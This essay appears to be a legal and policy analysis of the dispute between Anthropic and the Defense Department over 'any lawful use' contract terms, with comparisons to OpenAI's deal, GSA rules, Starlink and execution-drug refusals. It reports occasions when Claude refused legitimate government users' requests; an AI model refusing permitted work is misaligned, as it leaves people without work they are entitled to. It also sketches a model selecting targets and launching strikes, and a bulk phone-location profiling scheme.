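Anthropic argued that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing it for speaking publicly and by giving it no fair hearing. It estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue alone, far more than its agreement with the department was worth. More than a hundred business customers had told the company they were worried about the designation, and one partner had already replaced Claude with a rival's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

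The billions are Anthropic's own estimate, which assumes the broadest version of the ban, including the part the government's lawyers did not defend. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue had grown between April and June. Lin gave those reports little weight because by then the court's preliminary injunction had put the measures on hold.

### Two rulings

| | Judge Lin, California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September 2026 |
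|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Government action under review | The § 3252 designation, the Trump and Hegseth directives, and the steps agencies took to follow them | The § 4713 exclusion |
| Was there a supply chain risk? | No, because the statute concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms | Yes, the department had "ample support" for finding one |
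| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that it considered essential |
| Fair hearing | Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough |
| Result | Judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims | The court denied both of Anthropic's petitions |
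| Vote | One judge | 2 to 1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |

Lin also found that the department had skipped steps required by § 3252. Hegseth had asserted that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that the department had considered one, and six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The department replied that Michael's office had taken over AI-related assessments in a reorganisation and that any errors were harmless.

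Both rulings on supply chain risk could be correct because the statutes differ, and a company that is not an "adversary" under one could still be "any person" under the other. If "manipulate" covers any deliberate shaping of a product, training a model to refuse certain requests could qualify even when the supplier is open about it. On that reading, an agency head could probably exclude most leading AI companies, since they all train their models to refuse some things. The statute permits exclusion but does not require it, so much would depend on the agency head's restraint.

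Lin refused to read § 3252 as broadly as the government wanted. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The usual targets of the "supply-chain risk" label are companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

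Henderson's objection in the D.C. Circuit was apparently similar. According to Axios, Henderson said at the May hearing that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" on Anthropic's part and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the dissent as arguing that Anthropic fell within the definition of a supply chain risk. That would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

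Henderson had been willing to leave the exclusion in place while the case went on. On 8 April all three judges refused to suspend it but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains vital AI during a war.

### The same facts, read differently

The courts disagreed most plainly about the occasions when Claude refused requests from government users. Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had stopped it from performing their tasks "on more than one occasion", which the majority took as evidence that Anthropic's values could interfere with official work.

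Lin saw the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an ordinary customer service problem with the commercial version of Claude. Nothing showed that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

Both accounts can be true. The refusals happened, and they show that a model can refuse a legitimate government request. They are much weaker evidence about the version the military was using, which already had looser terms. Whether they count against Anthropic depends on whether the law is aimed at unreliable products or disloyal suppliers.

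The courts also differed over an overseas military operation that an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred using Claude in the operation, and said the dispute left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Lin saw only a single remark that Anthropic never acted on, and noted that Amodei had assured the department the company did not object.

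Lin's version better fits the evidence about what Anthropic did. The majority's version is about what the department could reasonably fear, and an officer who heard about the remark during the operation might well have been alarmed. Amodei's assurance should have settled the matter for that operation, but it did not bind the company in the next one.

Lin reasoned that the department controls when it deploys future models, so a worry about one it has not yet accepted is not an emergency, and there was time to hear Anthropic's side first. A hearing might have been useful, because Anthropic could have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo about the company's access to its models. Katsas's remark about the next three months suggests why the majority was less willing to wait, since an army that rejects each new model will soon be using an outdated one.

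### Contract or criticism?

Anthropic's free speech claim depended on why the government had acted. In the memo, Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to accept the department's terms, but also complained that the company had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Under the test Lin applied, once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way anyway. Lin thought that it had not proved this. The department had worked under the restrictions for two years, the record contained no supply chain concern until the dispute became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. Trump and Hegseth had also announced it on social media, with insults, before anybody had done the legal paperwork.

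The government responded that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and had faced consequences only when it refused the contract term. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing the term, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the government's argument to Lin that the department feared hidden changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures by signing. If so, the refusal cannot be the whole reason for the exclusion. The government could coherently answer that the refusal made officials fear hidden changes, but that answer treats a disagreement over contract terms as evidence of future sabotage.

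### What the government may do either way

Neither ruling requires the government to buy anything from Anthropic. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and the preliminary injunction had expressly allowed it to move to other providers by lawful means. After the D.C. Circuit ruling, the department may also stop its contractors from using Claude on its work. Anthropic may keep refusing the clause, but the courts disagreed about what consequences the government may impose for that refusal.

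A company that keeps its limits loses one large customer if the department can only switch suppliers, but it may also lose many customers who sell to the department if the department can exclude the company from contractors' work. Other suppliers can consider this larger risk when they decide whether to ask for limits of their own. Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI said the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

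The label can also do damage beyond its legal reach. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling does not require this, but a contractor may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that it was never used in the department's work.

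### The rehearing petition and the appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's ruling.

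The argument about motive may be the strongest, because it concerns the meaning of § 4713's words. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its reasoning when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general word in light of the specific ones before it. Against this reading, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have copied the narrower "adversary" from § 3252.

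Leon Panetta, a former secretary of defense and CIA director, has urged the full court to take the case. So have former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Their support makes it harder to portray Anthropic's position as hostile to the military, but it doesn't settle what the statute means. Morse's prediction that the full court will rehear the case rests on three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panel decisions that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

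Appeals in the California case go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction there on 2 April, and both sides then asked the court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. An appeal from the August judgment would put the meaning of § 3252 and the finding of retaliation before the Ninth Circuit. If the court agreed with Lin about retaliation, two appeals courts would have given opposite answers about the same dispute, which is a common reason for the Supreme Court to step in.

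Even a complete victory for Anthropic in California would not bring Claude back into the department's supply chain. The § 4713 exclusion has been in force since March, and only the D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or the department itself can lift it.

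## Is existing law enough without company limits?

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the law sets the customer's limits. In the two areas where Anthropic refused to give way, autonomous weapons and surveillance, American law forbids less than most people would probably guess. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a policy the Defense Department wrote for itself and can rewrite. On surveillance, no federal statute stops an agency from buying records about Americans that it would otherwise need a warrant to get. The government can admit all this and still object to Anthropic's terms, because its best argument is about who should fill these gaps in the law.

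### Why a supplier should not hold a veto

Voters can replace a president who misuses the army, and Congress can withhold money or make the defense secretary testify, but neither can replace a supplier's chief executive. After the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that decisions about military operations were for the president and the department to make, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objects only when a supplier tries to control lawful uses after making the sale.

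The majority in the D.C. Circuit's September ruling took a similar view, holding that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. The court still called Claude's potential for misuse as obvious as its power, and described how the model could pick out a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike.

Company limits also raise a practical worry, because a large operation runs on software from dozens of firms. If each firm could add its own list of forbidden missions, the strictest list would govern. The lists would not all reflect values that Anthropic's supporters share. A supplier whose owners disliked an ally could forbid the use of its software to defend that ally, just as Anthropic forbade mass surveillance.

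The technology industry's reply concerns the penalty. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the trade association CCIA objects that the majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", so an openly stated contract term can now count as a supply chain risk. Judge Henderson, dissenting, would have limited the statute to "nefarious actors" who use deception. The objection is a good one against excluding Anthropic from other companies' work, but it does not answer the accountability argument, since a department could keep control of every decision by buying from another vendor.

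The accountability argument has a different weakness. It depends on the assumption that when a contract defers to "the law", the public can hold the people who made that law responsible.

### Autonomous weapons

The law of war applies to every weapon. Commanders may not direct attacks at civilians, and they may not use a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, whether a person or a program selects the targets. But no American statute forbids weapons that select their own targets. The rule that directly covers such weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023.

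The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with systems in which a person supervises the weapon and can halt an attack, and with systems that engage only targets or groups of targets a person has selected. The directive permits all three, provided commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

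The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment requires a person to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and to determine that the use complies with the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. It does not require manual control, so the weapon can then act alone.

Suppose a commander studies a stretch of desert, concludes that no civilians are there, and releases forty drones to attack any armoured vehicle they find during the next six hours. Nobody sees the individual targets. The commander has made a considered decision about place, time and purpose. The department could reasonably call that appropriate, but Anthropic's prohibition would still keep Claude out of those drones.

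The directive still has some force. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Congress also requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through the end of 2029. No supplier could impose controls like these. As of April 2026, the department was not publicly known to have put Claude or any other leading model inside an autonomous weapon.

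Whether Anthropic's prohibition adds anything depends on how well the department's testing works. Amodei objected that today's models are too unreliable for the task. If the tests are sound, an unreliable model will fail them, and the prohibition won't deprive the military of anything. The prohibition matters if officials waive the review, or if a model passes the tests and then fails in conditions the tests didn't cover.

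For this use, "any lawful use" comes close to meaning "any use the customer's own policy allows". The department must notify Congress of a change to the directive but does not need its approval. Defenders of the department can fairly answer that Congress knows about the directive and has chosen not to go further.

### Surveillance and bought data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, so officials often need a warrant. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover records people give to a bank or phone company. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception, requiring police to get a warrant before obtaining a phone company's long-running record of where a customer has been. The Court called the decision narrow and did not address whether the government needs a warrant to buy similar records.

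The surveillance statutes mostly regulate ways of getting information other than buying it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order to wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. A later amendment lets agencies target foreigners abroad without individual orders, which also captures the messages of Americans who write to them. Another statute restricts what phone and internet companies may hand over to the government. None of these laws covers a data broker that collects locations from weather apps and games and sells them to any buyer.

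In a brief supporting Anthropic, filed with the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT argue that statutes do not prohibit agencies from buying data that would otherwise require a warrant or court order. They add that intelligence agencies interpret constitutional protections narrowly and that the means of enforcing those protections are weak.

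The Defense Department has bought such data. Charlie Savage reported in the New York Times in January 2021 that the Defense Intelligence Agency did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchases. The agency required analysts to get internal approval before searching American phone locations, and had granted it five times in two and a half years. In December 2023 the director of the National Security Agency confirmed to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency buys records of domestic internet traffic, but not its content.

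The profiling project described earlier shows how the rules fit together. Suppose a military counterintelligence office believes a foreign government is recruiting spies in a city with a naval base.

1. The office buys a year of phone locations for the whole city from a broker. The records carry device numbers and no names.
2. A language model works out where each phone spends the night and matches the addresses to names in marketing files, which are also for sale.
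3. The model flags everyone who visited the foreign government's consulate or whose routine changed suddenly, and writes a short profile of each person.

The office has tapped no phones, so the 1978 act's order requirement does not apply. It has demanded nothing from a phone company, so *Carpenter* does not clearly apply either. The department's manual on intelligence activities treats information that the public can buy as publicly available. The office must still need the information for an authorised mission, and counterintelligence qualifies. A court might decide that such a purchase is a search, but the people in the files are unlikely to learn of the purchase and sue. The department's lawyers could reasonably approve the project.

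| Contract term | What happens to the project |
|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | It goes ahead |
| Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance of Americans | It stops, since the model would be tracking a whole city |
| OpenAI's terms as published on 28 February 2026 | It probably goes ahead, because they forbid only "unconstrained monitoring" of "private information" |
| OpenAI's terms as amended on 2 March 2026 | It appears to stop, because they name bought data |

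The prohibition might stop the project from catching a spy. The office could look for one in other ways, such as seeking a court order, but for that it would need a named suspect.

### What OpenAI's agreement adds to the law

Hours after Hegseth moved against Anthropic, he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI would supply models for the same work. Altman said he had guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Observers wondered why Hegseth would agree to limits for OpenAI that he had refused Anthropic, and Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes their suspicion that the safeguards were weaker or even "completely toothless".

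The published extracts give some support to that suspicion. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract language first allows "all lawful purposes", then rules out independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which is a looser standard than control, so this restriction may forbid very little.

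Restating a law in a contract can still be useful. An outsider normally cannot enforce a department's internal directive, but OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke a rule that the contract repeats. OpenAI also argues that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later, weaker directive would not loosen the terms. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the directive by its date, but the sentence on human control mentions law and policy without a date, and the passage on intelligence refers to "applicable" directives. Unless other clauses deal with this, a court could read the undated references as meaning whatever rules are in force at the time.

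OpenAI puts more weight on how it delivers the model. The department can reach it only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. The company says this will let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines, which Anthropic could not do on the department's closed networks. It also argues that an autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. That is probably true for a missile whose radio link is jammed, but less clearly true for a drone with a steady connection.

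This arrangement largely fixes the enforcement problem, but it gives the supplier more power over operations. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters and can update them, so it could block a lawful request in the middle of a mission. The government had warned that Anthropic might do this, though Anthropic had no access to the delivered model. Trust may explain why the government treated the two companies differently. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, cited a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic and its increasingly hostile posture in negotiations, according to Axios. Those are reasons to distrust one company, which is hard to reconcile with a principle that no supplier may hold a veto.

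OpenAI's terms changed within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that critics doubted the contract would protect Americans' privacy, that Altman went back to Emil Michael to rework it, and that the two sides had not yet formally signed. The wording added on 2 March prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals", including through bought personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The counterintelligence office in the example might therefore have no access to OpenAI's models.

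The department seems to have accepted a named prohibition in the amendment, because no statute forbids the purchases it mentions. Three days earlier, the department had called Anthropic's insistence on a named prohibition a threat to national security. A department lawyer could still argue that the amendment adds nothing to existing law, since it opens with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" and covers only intentional surveillance.

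OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. Hegseth's January order also covers Google and xAI, and Fortune reported that Google has accepted the Pentagon's terms. If the two companies' agreements lack the wording of 2 March, an office that cannot use OpenAI's model for bulk profiling may be able to use Google's or xAI's.

### The General Services Administration's clause

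The civilian side of the government addressed the same question in its standard purchasing terms. The draft clause in the General Services Administration's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), issued in March, would have gone into contracts for AI bought through the agency. It would have overridden a seller's own terms of sale and service, according to Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *AI for Government* (2026).

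The March draft went further than "any lawful use". A law firm alert, Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, explains that the draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing to answer because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A supplier could not have relied on a named prohibition in a contract or a refusal trained into the model. The revised draft in June dropped both provisions and limited the licence to the purposes in the contract and the product's ordinary commercial features.

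The agency received more than 75 comments over the summer, then issued its final text as a deviation from its own regulations, which let it act before formal rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the final text kept the rule that the clause prevails over a supplier's conflicting terms. But if the final licence is as narrow as the June version, a supplier's ban on mass surveillance may not conflict with the clause, and an agency that wanted the ban removed would have to negotiate.

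The final clause also offers a milder answer to the fear of hidden changes. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails or degrades its performance. The government can run its own tests on the model and suspend its use at any time. A new refusal would probably count as degraded performance, although the wording seems aimed mainly at models that become less safe. Notice within seven days would not reassure a commander during a battle, but the department could ask for notice before delivery.

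The government has values of its own to protect. An earlier version of the clause banned embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in models. The final version replaces most of that ban with a duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity, but keeps the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content".

### What suppliers know, and whom they answer to

Suppliers know better than legislators how their models fail. OpenAI says it initially held back from classified work because its safeguards were not ready, a judgment Congress could hardly have made. But this knowledge supports some limits much better than others. Anthropic's engineers may know better than a general whether Claude confuses a school bus with a troop carrier, but they have no special expertise in how much privacy Americans should give up to catch spies. Their technical worry about surveillance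 is that Claude might collect more than an official intended. That worry justifies testing and supervision more readily than a permanent ban.

Companies have a simpler defence of their limits in the right to decline business, and even their critics accept most of it. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that a department that distrusts the company's model can stop doing business with it. An army that knows about a limit before the sale can look elsewhere, and a government that cannot do without the product may try to compel its supply under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do. It is doubtful that the Act could also force a company to drop its conditions, but a government that used it would have to defend the decision in public and perhaps in court.

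Companies can also act before legislators do. When OpenAI added limits on purchased data to its terms in March 2026, no statute covered the purchases, even though the practice had been public for years. Companies can move this quickly because they follow little formal procedure, which also worries critics. Altman could reopen the terms with one official in a weekend, and the change happened to favour privacy. Google deleted its weapons pledge with as little procedure. Customers can bargain over such changes and employees can protest, but the people the limits protect have no vote.

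Government accountability can also be weak. Much of an intelligence agency's work is secret, so voters who object to bulk profiling may never learn that it is happening. A company that publishes its refusal, as Anthropic did, at least makes the question public.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX's conduct in Ukraine is a hard case for anyone who wants companies to set limits. Its satellite internet service, Starlink, began working in Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army came to depend on it. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, where Starlink had no coverage. Ukrainian officials asked Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, to extend the service, and he refused.

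Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) said that Musk ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea. Isaacson corrected this soon after publication, because the coverage had never been on. Musk wrote that agreeing to Ukraine's request to turn it on would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later said that American sanctions on Crimea barred the company from doing so without the government's approval, and that a presidential order would have settled the matter. If so, existing law governed the decision more than Isaacson's original account suggests.

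In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company had also taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones, a use it had never intended. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage during Ukraine's counteroffensive around Kherson in the autumn of 2022 and that troops had lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Musk's fear of escalation was reasonable. The Biden administration was withholding long-range missiles from Ukraine at the time, partly because it had the same fear. But the administration answers to Congress and voters, and it can weigh intelligence that a satellite company does not have. Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to, and its officials had to make their case to one businessman while an operation was under way.

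The Crimea refusal is therefore much closer to the veto that Hegseth described than anything Anthropic is known to have done. Anthropic's two prohibitions were in the terms before the department first used the model, and the company could not enforce them remotely, whereas SpaceX controlled its network from hour to hour. In that respect, OpenAI's cloud deployment is more like Starlink than Claude Gov is, even though OpenAI's terms are more accommodating. A government that fears interference should worry most about a supplier's control of a running service, and it can reduce that risk by holding its own copy of a model or keeping a second supplier ready. In June 2023 the Pentagon addressed part of the problem by contracting with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, on terms it did not disclose.

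### Leaving it to Congress

Some of Anthropic's supporters would prefer that neither side make these rules. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who filed a brief for the company in the D.C. Circuit, has argued that Congress should set the limits on military AI. The civil liberties groups' brief also suggests a need for legislation, since a company's guardrails would matter much less if the law covered purchased data. A statute would bind government agencies whichever supplier they used, and it would stay in force if a company changed its policy.

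The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could do this by turning Directive 3000.09 into a statute, requiring the department to give more notice of how it uses AI models, or withholding money for uses that are too risky with current technology. The first option would stop the department from rewriting the directive on its own, but it would also put the undefined word "appropriate" into law unless Congress defined it. A funding ban could be more precise. For example, it could forbid spending on a weapon that uses a general-purpose language model to choose human targets, without affecting older missile defences.

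Congress's silence on surveillance is harder to interpret. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. Supporters of "any lawful use" can argue that legislators knew about the practice and let it continue, but that argument would be stronger if the Senate had debated and rejected the bill. A legislature may leave a gap in the law because it approves of the practice or because a few members can block a vote, and a contract that permits every lawful use allows the practice in either case.

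## When does one supplier's refusal reduce the forbidden use?

When no statute forbids a use, a customer refused by one supplier can try another. How much the refusal prevents therefore depends largely on how good the other suppliers are and how long it takes to switch. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months. Drug makers who barred their products from executions had more effect because all the approved manufacturers eventually refused. Some states went years without the drugs they wanted, though executions continued.

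### A formula for the effect

A simple formula separates the things that matter:

R = s × c × (1 − d)

R is the fraction of the forbidden use that the refusal prevents. s is the restricting suppliers' share of that use before they refuse, and c is how well they enforce the refusal, from 0 to 1. d is diversion, the share of the refused use that moves elsewhere. The formula is a simplification made for this comparison, not an established model.

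Suppose a supplier with a tenth of the market bans a use and enforces the ban very well (c = 0.9), but 95 per cent of the refused business goes to rivals. Then R is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.5 per cent. Now suppose suppliers with nine tenths of the market ban the use and enforce the ban less well (c = 0.8), but only 30 per cent of the refused business goes elsewhere. Then R is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent. Perfect enforcement would have added almost nothing to R in the first case, because rivals served nearly everyone the supplier turned away.

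The formula leaves out time. Diversion is usually low on the day of a refusal and rises as customers find substitutes, so a refusal can prevent a lot of use in its first month and very little by its third year. The formula also treats every diverted use as equally harmful. If a customer replaces a reliable product with an unreliable one, the refusal may do harm even though the amount of use falls.

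### Maven and face matching

When Google let its Project Maven contract lapse in 2019, Microsoft and Amazon were already working on the programme, so the Pentagon had other suppliers available. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other national security agencies now have a potential value of more than $1 billion, according to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times.

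Google enforced its refusal as fully as it could, by no longer supplying the work. Over seven years, though, other suppliers seem to have taken over nearly all of it. The programme also grew from analysing drone footage, the work Google gave up, into a platform that recommends targets. Google's exit may have slowed the Pentagon for a while, but there is no public evidence of how much.

The effect of the 2020 moratoria on police face matching is harder to estimate because the three companies' share of police use is unknown. If we guess that Amazon supplied a fifth of all police searches, enforced its halt perfectly and lost half of those searches to rivals, the halt would have prevented a tenth of all police searches. The Washington County sheriff stopped using the technology, so none of its searches moved to a rival, at least at first.

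### Replacing Claude

In early 2026, a refusal looked more likely to reduce the forbidden use. Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, and Emil Michael later called the department's reliance on a single model a mistake. If the department wanted a use that Anthropic forbade, it had no substitute ready on those networks.

Estimates of how long a replacement would take varied widely. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the products in use for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Michael expected minimal disruption, according to MeriTalk's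 *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*.

Removing Claude was awkward because it was built into other software. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build prompts and workflows in Maven, and had to rebuild parts of the system. According to Scientific American, staff had to remove each integration separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Meanwhile, some staff went back to querying large datasets by hand in Excel. Others stalled, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly in the hope that the two sides would settle.

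Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the Maven work had moved "months ago". On 5 October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The BBC's sources said that Claude had remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. This continued use fits Michael's account only if it was outside Maven.

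Removal thus took a little over seven months from Hegseth's order, about a month longer than the department had allowed and far less time than Saunders had estimated. Nobody has published a total cost. Saunders called the cost "substantial" and counted lost productivity as well as money.

It is also unclear how much worse off the military is. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok gave inconsistent answers, although those were earlier versions. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems, but partly blamed the government platform, which did not let staff build agents.

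The delay does not show that Anthropic's refusal prevented any use it was meant to prevent. Most of the disruption affected uses Anthropic had allowed, such as summarising intelligence and writing code. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). If that was true, there was little forbidden use to reduce; otherwise, the effect now depends on the terms the replacement suppliers accepted.

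The dispute has probably made the next refusal less effective. Fortune (2026) reported that after the talks with Anthropic failed, Michael turned to OpenAI, brought in xAI and pursued Google, saying "I want all of them". *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that smaller firms benefited too, with defence start-ups fielding calls from generals and investors. A department with several approved models can move work between them much faster than it moved off Claude.

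Anthropic, meanwhile, has had to warn investors that its position could cost it money. The prospectus for its stock market listing names lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm as possible results of government actions and attitudes towards the company, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Other suppliers now know that refusing can be expensive for a company and still leave the customer well supplied.

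### Drug makers and executions

The best case for refusal comes from pharmaceuticals. Until 2009 most American lethal injections used the same three drugs: sodium thiopental to anaesthetise the prisoner, a paralytic, and potassium chloride to stop the heart. *Behind the Curtain* (Konrad, 2018), a report for the non-profit Death Penalty Information Center, describes how that arrangement ended.

In early 2011 Hospira, the only American manufacturer of sodium thiopental, stopped making it. The company had planned to produce the drug in Italy but could not promise the Italian authorities that none would be used in executions, according to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Processing World. Ohio, Texas and several other states switched to pentobarbital. On 1 July the Danish company Lundbeck, the only firm licensed to make injectable pentobarbital for the United States, announced that it would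 keep the drug away from prisons. That year the European Union also banned exports of a sedative used in executions, according to DW, so some of the pressure on supply came from governments rather than companies.

Refusing to sell to prisons was not enough to keep drugs out of executions, because manufacturers sell mostly to wholesalers. Lundbeck had never sold directly to prisons, and its chief executive admitted that it therefore could not guarantee results, according to Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Company Restricts Access to Drug Used in U.S. Executions*. Manufacturers usually responded with distribution controls, supplying only chosen distributors that promised not to resell for executions. Pfizer adopted such controls for seven drugs in May 2016, according to ABA Journal's *Pfizer bans use of its drugs in executions through distribution controls*. It also promised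 to monitor the wholesalers closely, BioPharma Dive reported.

With Pfizer's announcement, all of the roughly 25 companies approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make these drugs had blocked their use in executions. *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* (Welsh-Huggins, 2016) attributes that count to Reprieve, a group that campaigns against the death penalty. The announcement changed less than the headlines suggested, because Pfizer had never been known to supply executions (*Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs*, The Intercept, 2016). However, Pfizer had recently bought Hospira, whose name appeared to be on the labels of potassium chloride that Arkansas held for executions.

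Some states did run short of execution drugs. In May 2016, Ohio had none, though it had set firm execution dates for more than two dozen prisoners. It had not executed anyone since January 2014. Alabama's prison department asked roughly 30 compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, for drugs, and all of them refused, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Companies Reiterate Opposition to Participating in Executions* (2025).

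Texas found a compounding pharmacy that would sell it pentobarbital, and a state law that took effect in 2015 keeps the supplier's name secret. Konrad counted 13 states that had passed new secrecy laws since January 2011. Between then and August 2018, 17 states carried out 246 lethal injections, and all but one of those states withheld the source of their drugs. Secrecy protects new suppliers, and it also weakens enforcement because a manufacturer cannot cut off a wholesaler that broke its promise without knowing which one did.

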